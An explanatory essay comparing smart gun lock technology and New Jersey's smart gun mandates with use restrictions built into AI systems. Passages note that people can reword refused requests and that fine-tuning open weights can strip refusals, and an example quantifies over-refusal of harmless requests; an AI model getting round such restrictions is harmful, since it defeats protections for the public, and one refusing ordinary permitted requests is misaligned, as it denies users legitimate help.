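# Lessons from smart gun mandates for building misuse restrictions into AI systems

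## What is a smart gun, and where can a use restriction be built into AI?

A smart gun, or personalized handgun, is a firearm with a built-in lock meant to let only authorised users fire it. The lock is intended to stop a child who finds a parent's pistol, or a suspect who takes a police officer's gun, from firing it. It would also make a stolen gun less useful to the thief. American engineers have worked on the idea since the mid-1990s. In 2002 New Jersey passed a law to make smart guns compulsory once buyers could get them, but replaced it in 2019 before it had taken effect.

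The lock is a built-in restriction, a limit on use that is part of the product. A user can break a law against shooting people, but a steel pin behind the trigger works whether or not the user knows the law. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) already build such restrictions into their products, and a government considering whether to require them faces a choice like New Jersey's. The engineering literature on smart guns covers only firearms, so each inference from guns to AI needs its own argument.

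### From grip to trigger

Every smart gun needs a way to recognize an authorized user and a way to stop anyone else from firing it. *A Review of Gun Safety Technologies* (Greene, 2013) calls these the authentication mechanism and the blocking mechanism. The review surveyed thirteen developers for the National Institute of Justice (NIJ), the research agency of the US Department of Justice. The two mechanisms are connected by an actuator, a small device that turns an electrical signal into movement. It may be a motor, a solenoid (a coil that moves a metal plunger when current flows), or a piezoelectric element, which changes shape under voltage.

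In a prototype that the gun maker Colt delivered in 2000, the user presses a switch by gripping the gun. The gun then sends a signal to a transceiver on the user's wrist, which sends back a code. A processor in the gun compares that code with a short list of authorised ones. If the code matches, a miniature motor pulls a blocking pin out of the trigger mechanism so that the pistol can fire.

A smart gun has to do all of this between the time someone grasps it and the time they need to fire. The National Academy of Engineering's *Technological Options for User-Authorized Handguns* (2005) allowed a quarter of a second for recognition. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories had proposed the same figure earlier, after police officers told them that a smart gun must be as quick to draw and fire as an ordinary one.

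Smart gun designs differ in what happens between checks. FN Manufacturing, another gun maker, built a prototype that stayed ready to fire after an authorised user let go of it. The electronics checked again at the next grip and disconnected the trigger only if they received no valid code. Designs also differ in what happens when the battery dies. The National Academy of Engineering wanted a police weapon to fail armed, so that an officer could still shoot, while a gun in a house with children could fail locked.

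Some guns ignite the cartridge with an electric pulse, and their lock can prevent firing by withholding that pulse. The American company Biofire sells a 9 mm pistol that fires this way, according to Biometric Update's *Biofire will avoid triggering regulation as biometric ‘Smart Gun’ reaches pre-orders* and a later report from the same outlet. When someone picks it up, a fingerprint sensor and a face sensor both start looking for a match, and the first to find one unlocks the gun. An infrared sensor in the grip then detects that a hand is still holding the gun, so, as New Atlas explained, the electronics don't have to repeat the identity check. Green lights show that the gun is unlocked and go out when the user sets it down. Michigan Public (2023) described a demonstration in which the company's founder, Kai Kloepfer, who was the only authorised user, picked up the pistol, aimed and fired.

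### Tokens and biometrics

Security engineers sort proofs of identity into what a person knows (a password), what a person has (a key) and what a person is (a fingerprint). Smart gun designers have mostly chosen between the last two.

A token is something the user carries, usually a ring, watch or bracelet with a radio tag inside. iGun Technology's M-2000 shotgun, developed in 1998, uses a ring. A lever in the stock switches on a radio reader with a range of two inches. The ring has no battery; it draws power from the reader's signal and returns a code. The gun requests a second code before it unlocks, and it locks again as soon as the user lets go or the ring moves out of range. Radio tags work through gloves and dirt, but the gun checks only for the ring, so a thief who takes both can fire it, and the owner can't use it without the ring.

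The German company Armatix got around this by combining a token with a secret. Its iP1 pistol works only within 15 inches of a matching watch, and the watch sends no signal until the wearer enters a five-digit code and chooses how long the authorisation will last, from one to eight hours. The National Academy of Engineering concluded that the only suitable tag was one implanted under the user's skin.

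A biometric lock measures the body, so the user has nothing to forget, but it can misread. Fingerprint sensors fail when the finger is dirty, cut, or at the wrong angle, which is why Biofire's pistol has a second, facial sensor, according to New Atlas. Most biometric sensors cannot read through a glove. Grip recognition, which the New Jersey Institute of Technology pursued for years, is meant to identify people by the pattern of pressure their hand makes in the first half-second of a trigger pull. Biometrics can also be copied. The National Academy of Engineering noted that a fingerprint pressed into jellied candy had fooled some fingerprint readers, and a person cannot change a copied fingerprint the way they would change a password.

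Both approaches have reached buyers. The Maryland Handgun Roster Board's *Status of Personalized Handgun Technology* (2026) counted three smart guns on sale in the United States in June 2026. Biofire's gun reads fingerprints and faces. Lodestar's LNK9 uses fingerprints, a code and a Bluetooth link, and Free State Firearms' Sentry uses a radio ring.

### Four ways a trigger pull can end

Greene judged a gun's performance only by whether it fired when someone pulled the trigger and whether that was the desired result. These two criteria give four possible outcomes. Greene calls it a "positive" when the gun fires, so a false positive is an unwanted shot and a false negative is a failure to fire when the shot was wanted.

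A request to an AI model can end in the same four ways. A model here is a program that produces text, code or images in response to a user's request, and a refusal is when the model declines to carry out a request. The AI column below extends Greene's scheme.

| Outcome | Greene's label | Smart gun | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A permitted use goes through | True positive | The owner fires at an attacker | A nurse asks for the maximum safe dose of a drug and gets it |
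| A forbidden use goes through (false acceptance) | False positive | A child fires a parent's pistol | A would-be poisoner gets instructions |
| The restriction blocks a forbidden use | True negative | The pistol stays locked in the child's hand | The model refuses the poisoner |
| The restriction blocks a permitted use (false rejection) | False negative | The pistol stays locked in the owner's hand | The model refuses the nurse |

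For AI, the terms "false acceptance" and "false rejection" are less likely to cause confusion than Greene's labels. People who build AI safety filters often call a request a "positive" when the filter flags it as harmful, so their false positive is a legitimate request that gets refused, such as a nurse's. Greene uses the term for the opposite error, accepting someone who should be refused. In AI, false rejection is also called over-refusal.

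Greene's outcomes include failures that the lock doesn't cause. A gun that jams in a fight produces a false negative even if it has no electronics. Similarly, an AI model may give a useless answer because it lacks the ability, rather than because of a restriction. The National Academy of Engineering used narrower measures that isolate the lock. Its false rejection rate is the number of times the system wrongly denies an authorised user, divided by the number of identification attempts. Its false acceptance rate is calculated the same way, but counts the times the system wrongly accepts an unauthorised user.

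A biometric lock's software scores how closely a new reading matches the stored one and unlocks the gun if the score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold keeps out more strangers but also more owners with wet hands. A better sensor can reduce both errors, but for any given sensor someone has to choose how much of one error to accept in order to reduce the other.

How to balance false rejection against false acceptance depends on who will use the gun. For police, the National Academy of Engineering put a low false rejection rate first, since an officer must be able to shoot. For guns in the home, it gave great weight to preventing false acceptance, because a child might pick one up. Developers' targets varied widely. FN Manufacturing wanted its pistol to recognise authorised users at least 99.95 per cent of the time and was willing to reject only 95 per cent of everyone else. Researchers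 at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, working with police officers' grips, aimed for one false rejection in 10,000 attempts and tolerated accepting one stranger in ten. Safe Gun Technology, a company in Georgia also designing for police, set a stricter limit on false acceptance (0.0001 per cent) than on false rejection (1 per cent).

A false acceptance rate per attempt can understate the risk when someone can try many times. If a lock wrongly accepts a stranger 5 per cent of the time and each try is independent, the chance of getting in at least once in *n* tries is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which exceeds one half by the fourteenth try. Real tries with the same finger are not independent, so this is only a rough guide. The National Academy of Engineering worried less about false acceptance for police because someone who has just grabbed an officer's gun lacks the time and composure to keep trying.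 A teenager alone in the house has both, as does someone who can spend an evening rewording a request that an AI system has refused.

The mix of harmless and harmful requests matters too. If 999 of every 1,000 requests to a model are harmless and the model wrongly refuses 1 per cent of those, it will refuse about ten harmless requests for every harmful one it receives, however well it handles the harmful ones.

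### Where an AI product can carry a restriction

A chatbot's model turns the user's text into numbers, combines them with billions of stored numbers called weights, and predicts what text should come next. During training, a program repeatedly runs examples through the model and adjusts the weights slightly to bring the output closer to the desired one. If the model refuses to explain how to make nerve gas, the refusal is a tendency that training has spread across many weights, not a rule that someone wrote into them.

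Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on far fewer examples than the original training used. Developers use it to teach a model to refuse some requests. Anyone with the weights can also use it to add abilities or remove the refusals.

Most users never have the weights. They send requests over a network to a hosted model, which runs on its developer's or another provider's computers, and get back only the answers. Developers can train a use restriction into a hosted model or put it in a separate filter that checks the request or the draft answer and can block it.

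Some models have open weights, meaning that the developer publishes the weights and anyone can download the model, run it on their own computers and alter it. A separate filter offers little protection for these models, because whoever runs the model can leave the filter out. Any lasting restriction has to be in the weights themselves. The developer can, for instance, keep dangerous material out of the training data or train the model so that its refusals are hard to remove.

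The third place to build in a restriction is the chip. Training and running large models takes specialised chips, and a manufacturer could give these a hardware-enabled mechanism, a feature that reports or limits where or how a chip is used. It is hard to tell from the numbers a chip multiplies whether a model is writing a poem or designing a weapon, so restrictions at this level tend to concern things such as which country the chip is in or whether its owner has a valid licence.

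### Who is asking, and what is asked

A smart gun's lock checks only the user's identity. Once it recognizes the owner's fingerprint, the owner can shoot at a paper target or at a spouse. According to the National Academy of Engineering, suicides made up 57 per cent of handgun deaths in the United States in 2001. A lock could have hindered those who used a relative's gun, but it would have unlocked for those who used their own.

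A chatbot's refusals depend mostly on the content of the request, whereas a smart gun checks who is holding it. A pharmacist and a poisoner can type the same question about lethal doses, and either can claim to be a pharmacist, so they can't be told apart from the text alone. The difference is one of degree, because providers of hosted models know something about their customers and can loosen limits for accounts they have vetted. A chip that checks for a licence or a location is more like a smart gun than like a chatbot.

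This difference affects what counts as an error. A smart gun has a list of enrolled users, so a tester can count the lock's mistakes without dispute. No such list exists for AI requests. Two sensible people may disagree about whether a model should explain how a particular poison works, and if it refuses, one will record a false rejection and the other a success. Greene's phrase "the desired result" leaves open whose desire is meant. That question comes up with every borderline AI request, but for guns it seldom matters until an authorised owner commits a crime, when the lock has made no mistake and the result is still a disaster.

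### Control after the sale

The other difference is what the seller can still do once the product is in use. Biofire's pistol has no Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or GPS. In answers to buyers' questions printed by The Truth About Guns, the company says that nobody, including Biofire, can reach the gun remotely. This appeals to buyers who fear that someone could switch off their gun from afar, but it also means that Biofire cannot tighten or repair the lock remotely. The holder, meaning whoever physically has the gun, can work on the lock indefinitely with whatever tools they have. After the sale, the restriction therefore depends on its tamper resistance, which is the effort a holder needs to remove it.

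A gun seller could keep more control than that. The National Academy of Engineering imagined that each weapon would have an administrator who adds and removes users, and that an armourer, dealer or manufacturer would act as "super administrator" in case the administrator could no longer grant access. It also warned that connecting the gun to a remote server would create security and privacy risks.

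The developer of a hosted model keeps nearly all the control over it. If users find a wording that gets past the refusals, the developer can change the filter for everyone the next day, and it can close the accounts of people who abuse the service. Users depend on a product that may change or disappear without their consent. A developer that publishes the model's weights gives up that control. It cannot recall the copies, and anyone who fine-tunes away the refusals can share the altered model with others, while defeating the lock on a smart gun unlocks only that gun.

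A chip's design determines whether its maker can still restrict its use after selling it. The buyer has the hardware, often in another country, so a limit fixed in the silicon would leave the maker in much the same position as Biofire. But a maker could also design a chip to need a new digital licence every few months, and could then restrict the buyer's machine by declining to renew the licence.

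## What did New Jersey's smart gun law require, and why was it replaced?

New Jersey's governor signed the Childproof Handgun Law on 23 December 2002, when no company had a smart gun on sale. The law banned the sale of other handguns, but the ban would not take effect until a smart gun reached a dealer somewhere in the United States. The law did not require anyone to make smart guns, but in *Chapter 130* the New Jersey Legislature gave its purpose as "fostering the development of personalized handguns by firearms manufacturers". The state had already budgeted $1 million for the technology in a single year, a fifth of what the federal government allotted that year.

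### The 2002 law, clause by clause

The law defined a personalized handgun as one that "may only be fired by an authorized or recognized user". The maker had to build the lock in during manufacture, and the lock had to work automatically and be hard to deactivate. Legislators left the method open, naming radio tags, fingerprints and magnetic encoding among the possibilities.

The law's definition of a smart gun set no error rates. Read literally, it required a lock that never let an unauthorized person fire the gun. It was vaguer about how often the lock could wrongly block an authorized user. The attorney general had to find that the gun met the reliability standards its maker applied to ordinary handguns, or the industry's usual standards if the maker had none. Ordinary handguns have no lock that could misread the owner, so those standards could not determine how often a smart gun's lock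 was allowed to fail.

The attorney general also had to report to the governor and the legislature on whether such a gun was available, first about six months after the law took effect and then every six months until one was. The availability trigger, the clause that would activate the ban, required only that one manufacturer deliver one production model that met the definition to one licensed dealer in New Jersey or any other state. A prototype did not count, but nobody had to buy the gun. The act set no maximum price or minimum supply, and it did not require a choice of calibres. It also had no clause to lift the ban if the only qualifying maker later went out of business.

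Accounts differ on how long dealers would then have had. MPR News' *A New Jersey law that's kept smart guns off shelves nationwide* (2014) gave the delay as 30 months, while Courthouse News gave it as three years. Both figures are consistent with the statute. On the first day of the 24th month after reporting that a smart gun was available, the attorney general had to direct the state police to list approved models. The police had up to six months to do so, and the ban began on the first day of the sixth month after they delivered the list. The delay would therefore have been about 30 months if the police produced the list at once and about three years if they took the full six months. Had the attorney general reported in November 2014 that a smart gun was available, the ban would have begun between 1 May and 1 November 2017.

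From that day, licensed manufacturers and dealers could not bring a handgun into the state, sell it or transfer it unless it was a smart gun or an antique. Knowingly doing so was a fourth-degree crime. The ban did not cover rifles or shotguns, and people could keep the handguns they already owned.

Dealers could still sell ordinary handguns to police forces, federal officers and the military for official use, and to people who needed them only for certain sanctioned shooting competitions. Once the list existed, a seven-member commission made up almost entirely of law enforcement officials would meet at least once a year to consider whether smart guns were fit for police work. If it decided they were, the attorney general could extend the ban to police sales. Until then, the state would have required households buying a handgun to choose a type it had not yet judged fit for its own officers.

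### The missing reports and the Armatix pistol

The attorney general's office seems to have reported nothing for about a decade. When gun-control campaigners asked for the reports, an official replied in March 2013 that the office had filed one in 2003, which he could not find, and none from 2004 to 2012. The Brady Campaign to Prevent Gun Violence and a local chapter of the Million Mom March sued in May 2014, seeking a court order to make the attorney general comply. Courthouse News reported their argument that his failure to report could postpone the ban. The timetable started with his report, not with the delivery of a gun, so an attorney general who never reported could delay the ban indefinitely.

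By then, dealers in California and Maryland had each offered a smart gun and then backed out under pressure. The pressure on the Maryland dealer included death threats.

The attorney general's office produced its report that November and considered one gun, the Armatix iP1. The New Jersey Attorney General's *Attorney General’s Report to the Governor and the Legislature* (2014) says the pistol works only within 10 inches of a matching watch. The office accepted that a radio-tag design could qualify in principle, because the statute named radio tags. But once the wearer had enabled the pistol, anyone could fire it while the watch was close enough. An attacker might grab the gun and fire it within 10 inches of the owner's wrist, or might take the watch as well. The iP1 therefore failed the requirement that only an authorised user could fire it, and the office did not go on to consider its reliability.

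This reasoning follows the words "may only be fired by", but it is hard to reconcile with the statute's list of acceptable technologies, because any gun that checks for a ring or a watch has the same weakness. Perhaps only an implanted tag, which the National Academy of Engineering preferred, would have satisfied the attorney general. A fingerprint lock might have done better than the iP1, even though it too sometimes accepts a stranger, because the report's objection was to what the iP1 allowed "as a matter of design" and not to occasional mistakes.

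The campaigners dropped their suit, which had won them a report but no ban. Jonathan Lowy of the Brady Center nevertheless told Courthouse News that the state had "finally begun to implement" the law. The next report was due in May 2015.

### Who gained and who lost from the first sale

The availability trigger offered a large reward to the company that owned the right patent, but it also gave nearly everyone else in the handgun business a reason to stop that company from delivering its first gun.

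Suppose handgun sales in New Jersey earn manufacturers a combined profit of $10 million a year, and a new company with no other products owns the patent on the only lock that qualifies. When the ban begins, half of all buyers choose to go without a new handgun rather than buy a smart one, and the manufacturers' combined profit falls to $5 million. They must all now use the patented lock, and they pay half of their remaining profit to the patent's owner.

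| Party | Yearly profit before the ban | Yearly profit under the ban | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent holder and first seller | $0 | $2.5 million | Gains $2.5 million |
| Rival maker with 40 per cent of sales | $4 million | $1 million | Loses $3 million |
| New Jersey dealer | $100,000 | $50,000 | Loses $50,000 |

The patent holder does very well because the state has made every competitor its customer. But the other manufacturers together lose $7.5 million a year, three times what the patent holder gains, so they can afford to spend more on preventing the first delivery than the patent holder can on making it. New Jersey's dealers also lose, as do residents who want an ordinary handgun.

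The patent holder still needs a dealer, and the dealer may be in California, where the ban would not apply. A dealer who makes $300,000 a year might expect to add $10,000 from smart guns. If customers who oppose the New Jersey ban take away 5 per cent of his existing business, he loses $15,000 and ends the year $5,000 worse off. The patent holder could cover the $5,000, but its reward would be at least 30 months away and would depend on the attorney general agreeing that the gun qualified. If the company put the chance of that at one in five, its $2.5 million a year would be worth only $500,000 a year in expectation, before discounting for the wait.

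Once the attorney general had reported that a smart gun was available, other dealers could stock one without bringing the ban any closer, so each dealer was better off letting someone else go first. Opponents could concentrate on whichever dealer was about to do so. An established gun maker risked even more by going first, because angry customers in every state could stop buying its ordinary guns.

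The result depends heavily on how many buyers would refuse a smart gun. If none did, the manufacturers' profit would stay at $10 million, half of it would go to the patent holder, and the losses would equal the gain. When some buyers do refuse, the losses exceed the gain by the profit on the guns they no longer buy. A trigger like New Jersey's is therefore less risky when a legislature expects buyers to welcome the safeguard. The same arithmetic should hold for a law that made an AI safeguard compulsory as soon as one developer offered it, although New Jersey's experience is only suggestive evidence of that.

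The dealers in California and Maryland who faced abuse in 2014 had not brought the ban any closer, because the attorney general later found that the iP1 did not count as a smart gun under the law. The dealers could not have known this beforehand. Manufacturers could ask for a ruling on their guns, but only to get them onto the list of approved models, and the police would not start compiling that list until two years after the attorney general had reported that a smart gun was available.

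### From a ban to a duty to stock

In May 2014, Loretta Weinberg, the state Senate majority leader and one of the law's main sponsors, offered to introduce a bill to repeal the law if the National Rifle Association, the country's largest gun-rights group, agreed not to stand in the way of smart guns. By then critics were blaming the law for keeping the guns off shelves across the country. Whether or not they were right, their criticism gave a sponsor who wanted people to be able to buy smart guns a reason to give up the ban.

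She later sponsored a replacement bill, *NJ S3249*, which would have required gun shops to carry smart guns but let them keep selling other guns. Gun-rights groups still objected. "If you want this technology to develop, take the mandates out," Scott Bach of the Association of New Jersey Rifle and Pistol Clubs told a Senate committee, according to Biometric Update. Both houses passed the bill, but Governor Chris Christie let it die unsigned when the legislative session ended in January 2016 (a pocket veto). The 2002 law therefore stayed in force, but its ban had still not taken effect.

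His successor, Phil Murphy, signed a similar bill on 16 July 2019. All fifteen sponsors of the new act, the New Jersey Legislature's *NJ S101* (2019), were Democrats, though Republicans had been among the main sponsors of the 2002 law. The act repealed the ban, the trigger and the attorney general's duty to report. In their place it created a Personalized Handgun Authorization Commission to set standards and keep a roster of approved smart guns.

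Under the 2019 act, dealers have 60 days after the first gun is added to the roster to offer at least one approved model. They must display it where customers can see it, with a sign explaining how it differs from other handguns, and take orders for any other model on the roster. A dealer who sells the last one has 21 days to order another. The fine is up to $500 for a first offence and up to $1,000 for a second, and a third brings a six-month suspension of the dealer's licence. The act also makes it a minor offence to tamper with a smart gun's lock without permission. The 2002 law had no such rule for gun holders.

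The change greatly reduces what opponents stand to lose. In the example above, the rival maker keeps its $4 million, minus any business it loses to smart guns in open competition, and the dealer has to stock one more pistol.

Legislators also rewrote the definition of a smart gun. It now has to be "reasonably resistant to being fired" by anyone but an authorised user, which allows for a lock that sometimes fails. The criteria also cover any separate object the user needs to fire the gun, such as a watch or a ring. The Armatix pistol might have met these criteria, but Armatix was no longer trying to sell it.

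### The commission and its roster

The new system moved slowly. The act took effect in February 2020 and required all appointments to the commission within six months. The governor named four public members in April 2021, about eight months late (New Jersey Governor's Office, *Governor Murphy Announces Appointments to Personalized Handgun Authorization Commission*, 2021). The commission includes seats for a paediatrician, a campaigner against handgun violence, someone from the gun trade or a gun-rights group, and an expert in radio tags or biometrics. The Personalized Handgun Authorization Commission's *Public Session Meeting Minutes* (2023) mention meetings from January 2022 onwards and record that on 23 June 2023, with no member of the public attending, the five commissioners present unanimously adopted a set of standards.

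The Personalized Handgun Authorization Commission's *Performance Standards and Qualifying Criteria Resolution* (2023) lists nine criteria. The first three repeat the act: the gun must be reasonably resistant to unauthorised users, the technology must be a permanent part of it, and the design must not let anyone readily deactivate that technology. Two more require that the gun not go off when mishandled and not deform when fired. The other four cover legal compliance, honest packaging, the maker's licences and who may apply.

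None of the commission's nine standards specifies how often the gun must fire for its owner, though a failure to fire is what matters most to someone buying a gun for self-defence. The commissioners had looked for reliability standards in general use in the industry and found only one, a voluntary standard on whether a gun fires by accident when someone drops or mistreats it. A pistol that failed to recognise its owner's fingerprint one time in ten could apparently meet all nine standards, unless the commission's tests turned out to be stricter than the standards themselves.

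The commission's ninth standard has had the largest practical effect so far. The New Jersey Revised Statutes' *Section 2C:58-2.9* (2023) lets "a manufacturer or other entity" ask the commission to approve a gun and requires the applicant to pay for the testing. That wording alone would let a campaign group buy a smart gun and submit it. The ninth standard requires the application to come from the maker or its authorised distributor or dealer, or to have their consent. Under the 2002 law, any maker could have set off the mandate through a delivery made in the ordinary course of business. Under the commission's rules, a maker cannot set off the dealers' duty unintentionally, and one that dislikes the duty can choose not to apply.

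Biofire's chief executive, Kai Kloepfer, told The Trace (2023) that he had no plans to submit the company's pistol to the commission. The duty to stock would guarantee Biofire a place in every gun shop in the state, so his decision shows that he saw little value in a compulsory market. Biofire loses few sales by staying off the roster, because the act doesn't stop anyone from selling an unlisted smart gun. It only forbids dealers to claim that the commission has approved it.

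Even a willing applicant would have had to wait for an application process. In July 2023, the New Jersey Office of the Attorney General's *Commission establishes key benchmarks for personalized ‘smart’ handguns* (2023) listed that process and testing protocols as the next steps. In April 2025, the office's web page *Personalized Handgun Authorization Commission (PHAC)* still described the commission as creating a listing process. The roster appears to be empty in 2026, since the gun-control organisation Giffords was still describing the first listing as yet to happen in August.

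Other states have meanwhile approved Biofire's pistol. The Massachusetts Executive Office of Public Safety and Security's *Approved Firearms Roster* (2026) lists it with a date of February 2025. Maryland approved it in December 2024, which allows dealers to sell the gun but does not require them to stock it.

### Maryland's annual reports

Maryland passed its Responsible Gun Safety Act in 2000, two years before New Jersey passed its ban. The act requires the state's Handgun Roster Board to review smart gun technology every year and report to the governor and the legislature by 1 July. The board must consider how many models and calibres are on sale and what government laboratories or other experts have found. Maryland's definition of a personalized handgun, as Giffords summarised it, is close to New Jersey's original one. But the board's reports do not trigger a ban or a duty to stock smart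 guns.

The board issued its twenty-fifth annual report in 2026, while New Jersey's attorney general issued none for nine years in a row. Different stakes may explain this. If the attorney general had reported that a smart gun was available, the countdown to a ban would have started, so not reporting was somewhat safer politically. Neglect would explain the missing reports equally well, since for most of those years there was no gun to report on.

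Maryland's approach has produced little more than a record. The Maryland Handgun Roster Board relies on published material, commissions no tests, and knows of no new study of the technology since 2013. It approved Biofire's pistol over some members' objections, and stressed that approval meant only that Marylanders may buy the gun, not that the board thought it safer than any other.

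## Who opposed smart guns, and on what grounds?

Most of the opposition to smart guns came from gun owners. Manufacturers, police officers and some supporters of gun control also objected for their own reasons, several of which would have applied even if New Jersey had never passed a law.

### Gun-rights groups and the fear of a ban

The National Rifle Association (NRA) says it opposes laws requiring smart guns but not the guns themselves. *Poll Finds Americans Skeptical of So-called Smart Guns* (2013), published by the group's lobbying arm, NRA-ILA, warned that the technology could lead to a ban on every gun without it. On this view, even a smart gun that nobody had to buy was a threat, because legislators could cite it as proof that a safer gun existed and then ban the rest.

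New Jersey had written nearly that sequence into law, since a delivery to a dealer in any state could trigger its ban. Kopel (2003), in *Smart Guns*, an article for the NRA, called the act a gun ban by another name a month after the governor signed it. That was accurate for new handguns from New Jersey dealers, but less accurate for gun ownership in general, since the ban didn't cover existing handguns or any rifles or shotguns. The ban also applied only in New Jersey, so a Californian who fought the sale of a smart gun in California was protecting buyers in New Jersey, unless he expected his own state to pass a similar law.

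He had some reason to expect it. Wirsbinski (2001), in *“Smart Gun” Technology Update*, a report for Sandia National Laboratories, noted that legislators in several states had introduced bills to require smart guns, though none had passed by then. IEEE Computer Society's *Is It Time Now for Smart Guns* described a federal bill that would have required the technology on all new handguns from 2020 and made dealers retrofit used ones within ten years. Congress has never passed such a law.

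Wirsbinski also recorded a more extreme fear, that legislators would outlaw ordinary guns before anyone could make a smart one, leaving no guns to buy. New Jersey's law offered only limited protection against this, because a single available smart gun model was enough to trigger the mandate.

Media Matters, in *The National Rifle Association's Campaign To Stop Smart Guns* (2014), accused the NRA of attacking smart guns while professing to oppose only mandates. The NRA did publish a scathing review of one smart gun, the Armatix iP1. According to NRA-ILA's *“Smart Guns,” Dumb Policy* (2023), its testers needed 20 minutes to pair the pistol with its watch, then at least seven button presses and 12 seconds before they could fire, and misfires were common. But a group that opposed only mandates could still criticize a bad pistol, so the review doesn't prove the accusation. Larry Pratt of Gun Owners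 of America went further than the evidence allowed when he said on television that smart guns fail 20 per cent of the time, a claim that Sanders (2014), in *Gun advocate Larry Pratt says ‘smart guns’ fail 20 percent*, rated false.

The timing of the opposition suggests that gun groups objected to more than mandates. *Smart guns*, Parloff's (2015) investigation for Fortune, found that many gun groups had opposed the technology before anyone conceived of the New Jersey law. When 60 Minutes asked Loretta Weinberg, the law's sponsor, whether the gun lobby would let smart guns go forward if the law were repealed, she answered "No" (NRA-ILA, 2015).

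Still, some people who don't want to stop smart guns also object to mandates. Biofire's Kai Kloepfer says he opposes mandates of any kind because burdening gun shops makes them less willing to support the technology.

### Manufacturers and the courts

The National Shooting Sports Foundation (NSSF), the firearm industry's trade group, takes the same public position as the NRA. NSSF's *Factsheet Smart Gun* (2021) calls the technology immature and adds that not every buyer needs or wants it. Its members also worried about liability, a concern the NRA's members did not share. Larry Keane, the group's general counsel, told Parloff that if a company put the lock on one model and someone had an accident with another, a plaintiff's lawyer would find an expert to say that the second gun was defective because the company knew how to make a safer one.

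If Keane was right, a company could not safely try out one smart gun, because the courts might in effect require the lock on everything else it sold, and repealing New Jersey's law would not have removed that risk. The National Academy of Engineering thought a lawsuit on these grounds would be difficult to win. In most states the plaintiff would have to show that the gun's risks outweighed its usefulness, and a court could not demand a technology that made the product substantially more expensive. *Technologies of Violence*, a 2025 law review article, points out that federal statutes also shield gun makers from much of the liability that other industries face. Even so, a manufacturer might prefer to avoid the legal fees of defending such a lawsuit.

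The prototypes suggest that gun companies had trouble making smart guns. Colt's were too unreliable for serious test firing, according to Greene, and Smith & Wesson planned to deliver 50 but delivered only two. Some campaigners, however, thought the companies were holding back. Bryan Miller, who helped lead the fight for New Jersey's law, told WHYY's *A Jersey mystery* that gun companies "all know very well how to make these guns" and had refused.

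### What police officers told Sandia

Sandia's researchers began with the police because suspects were killing officers with the officers' own guns. In the mid-1990s they sent out a questionnaire and received more than 300 replies from people with varying experience and duties. They asked respondents to rate how strongly they agreed with statements about smart guns, and to list their two main concerns about a smart gun and two ways it could cause them problems.

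The researchers sorted the written answers into categories such as reliability, cost and acceptance by officers. Greene reports that reliability came up almost three times as often as any other concern. The first requirement on Sandia's resulting list was that the technology must not make a gun significantly less reliable than existing firearms.

Both open questions were about drawbacks, so the answers rank officers' worries but don't show how many officers would have refused a smart gun. Officers were setting a demanding standard for smart guns, not criticising ones they had used, since there were essentially none to try. The National Institute of Justice (1996) called their requirements "very idealistic" in its summary of the study. Sandia took its own target for resisting radio interference from a military sidearm. Wirsbinski later judged that this target exceeded what police needed, and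 instead proposed double the field strength that one carmaker used to test its vehicles.

Officers had good reason to be strict. The National Academy of Engineering counted 50 officers killed with their own weapons between 1994 and 2003, about five a year. The figure had been about 15 a year in the 1980s, and an official at the National Institute of Justice partly credited better holsters, body armour and training for the fall. A lock could therefore save only a few officers a year, while a fault in it could endanger any officer who drew a gun.

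Suppose, to use invented numbers, that officers nationwide have to fire in self-defence 1,000 times a year. If a lock failed once in every 200 times, five officers a year would have a gun that did not fire. Not all of them would die, but the lock would also not save every officer whose gun a suspect grabbed.

Later comments from police were similar. A sheriff in Washington State said at a 2015 symposium that he would be interested if the technology worked "110 percent of the time". James Pasco of the Fraternal Order of Police, a large police union, said officers should not be guinea pigs for a gun nobody had seen. In response, the federal government consulted police agencies and, in November 2016, issued baseline specifications for what they would accept in a service pistol with a built-in lock, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Some officers were open to the idea. Police1's *Are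 ‘smart guns’ the answer for improved policing?* reported both interest and worries about hacking among 400 law enforcement professionals.

### What the police exemption told other buyers

By 2001, nearly every bill to require smart guns exempted the police. Wirsbinski took this as a sign of how much officers needed a reliable weapon, but many gun owners thought it showed that smart guns weren't good enough.

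Their inference was reasonable up to a point. A buyer cannot easily find out how often a lock will fail in an emergency, so it makes sense to watch better-informed buyers. Police forces know guns well and had an extra reason to want the lock, because suspects grab officers' weapons. If even the police did not want it, a householder might well hesitate. Firearms Policy Coalition's *Obama Misfires on Mandated DOJ Smart Gun Report* asked why a civilian should risk their life on a technology that police found too risky. Bearing Arms' *The Carrie Nation of the Gun Prohibitionist Movement Lies to America Again* (2014) claimed, without giving a source, that police unions had lobbied fiercely for their exemptions. Kopel objected on moral grounds, arguing that the legislature approved of armed self-defence only for government employees.

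But police and households need different things from a gun. An officer may have to fire in gloves or in the rain, or pick up a wounded colleague's weapon, and the National Academy of Engineering expected police requirements to be stricter for that reason. A family with a toddler also has more to gain from a lock than an officer does. Households have emergencies too, though. Scott Bach, who led New Jersey's NRA affiliate, asked what would happen if the owner was out and a spouse needed the gun, or if an attacker had injured the hand that unlocked it. A maker can solve the first problem by letting the owner enrol several users, but the second is harder.

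Legislators could have sent the opposite signal by having police adopt the guns first. Parloff thought that the market would be transformed if a single police or military unit chose Armatix's planned 9 mm pistol. An AI law that exempted government agencies might raise similar suspicions, although an agency could want an unrestricted model because its work is unusual rather than because the restriction is faulty.

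### Gun-control advocates who feared new owners

Some people who wanted fewer guns in American homes worried that smart guns would sell too well. NSSF (2019) attributed this objection to the Violence Policy Center, a gun-control research group it opposes, but quoted no statement by the group. The group's own page on the subject, *“Smart” Guns*, takes no position on the guns and calls for a realistic assessment of what they can achieve and what risks they bring.

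Philip Cook, an economist who studies gun violence, argued at a 2002 National Academy of Engineering workshop that smart guns could create new risks while reducing old ones. According to the National Academies, he compared them to seat belts and air bags, which had done both. Safer handguns might lead more people to own one, and some owners might feel confident enough to leave theirs loaded and without any other lock. *Smart Guns, the Law, and the Second Amendment* (Stevenson, 2020) treats this less careful storage as moral hazard, the tendency of people to take more risks when they feel protected.

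The gun's sellers also expected it to attract new owners, and they welcomed that. Armatix aimed its pistol at young parents who wanted protection but feared having a firearm near their children. Andy Raymond, the Maryland dealer who planned to stock it, expected it to bring new people to the pro-gun side.

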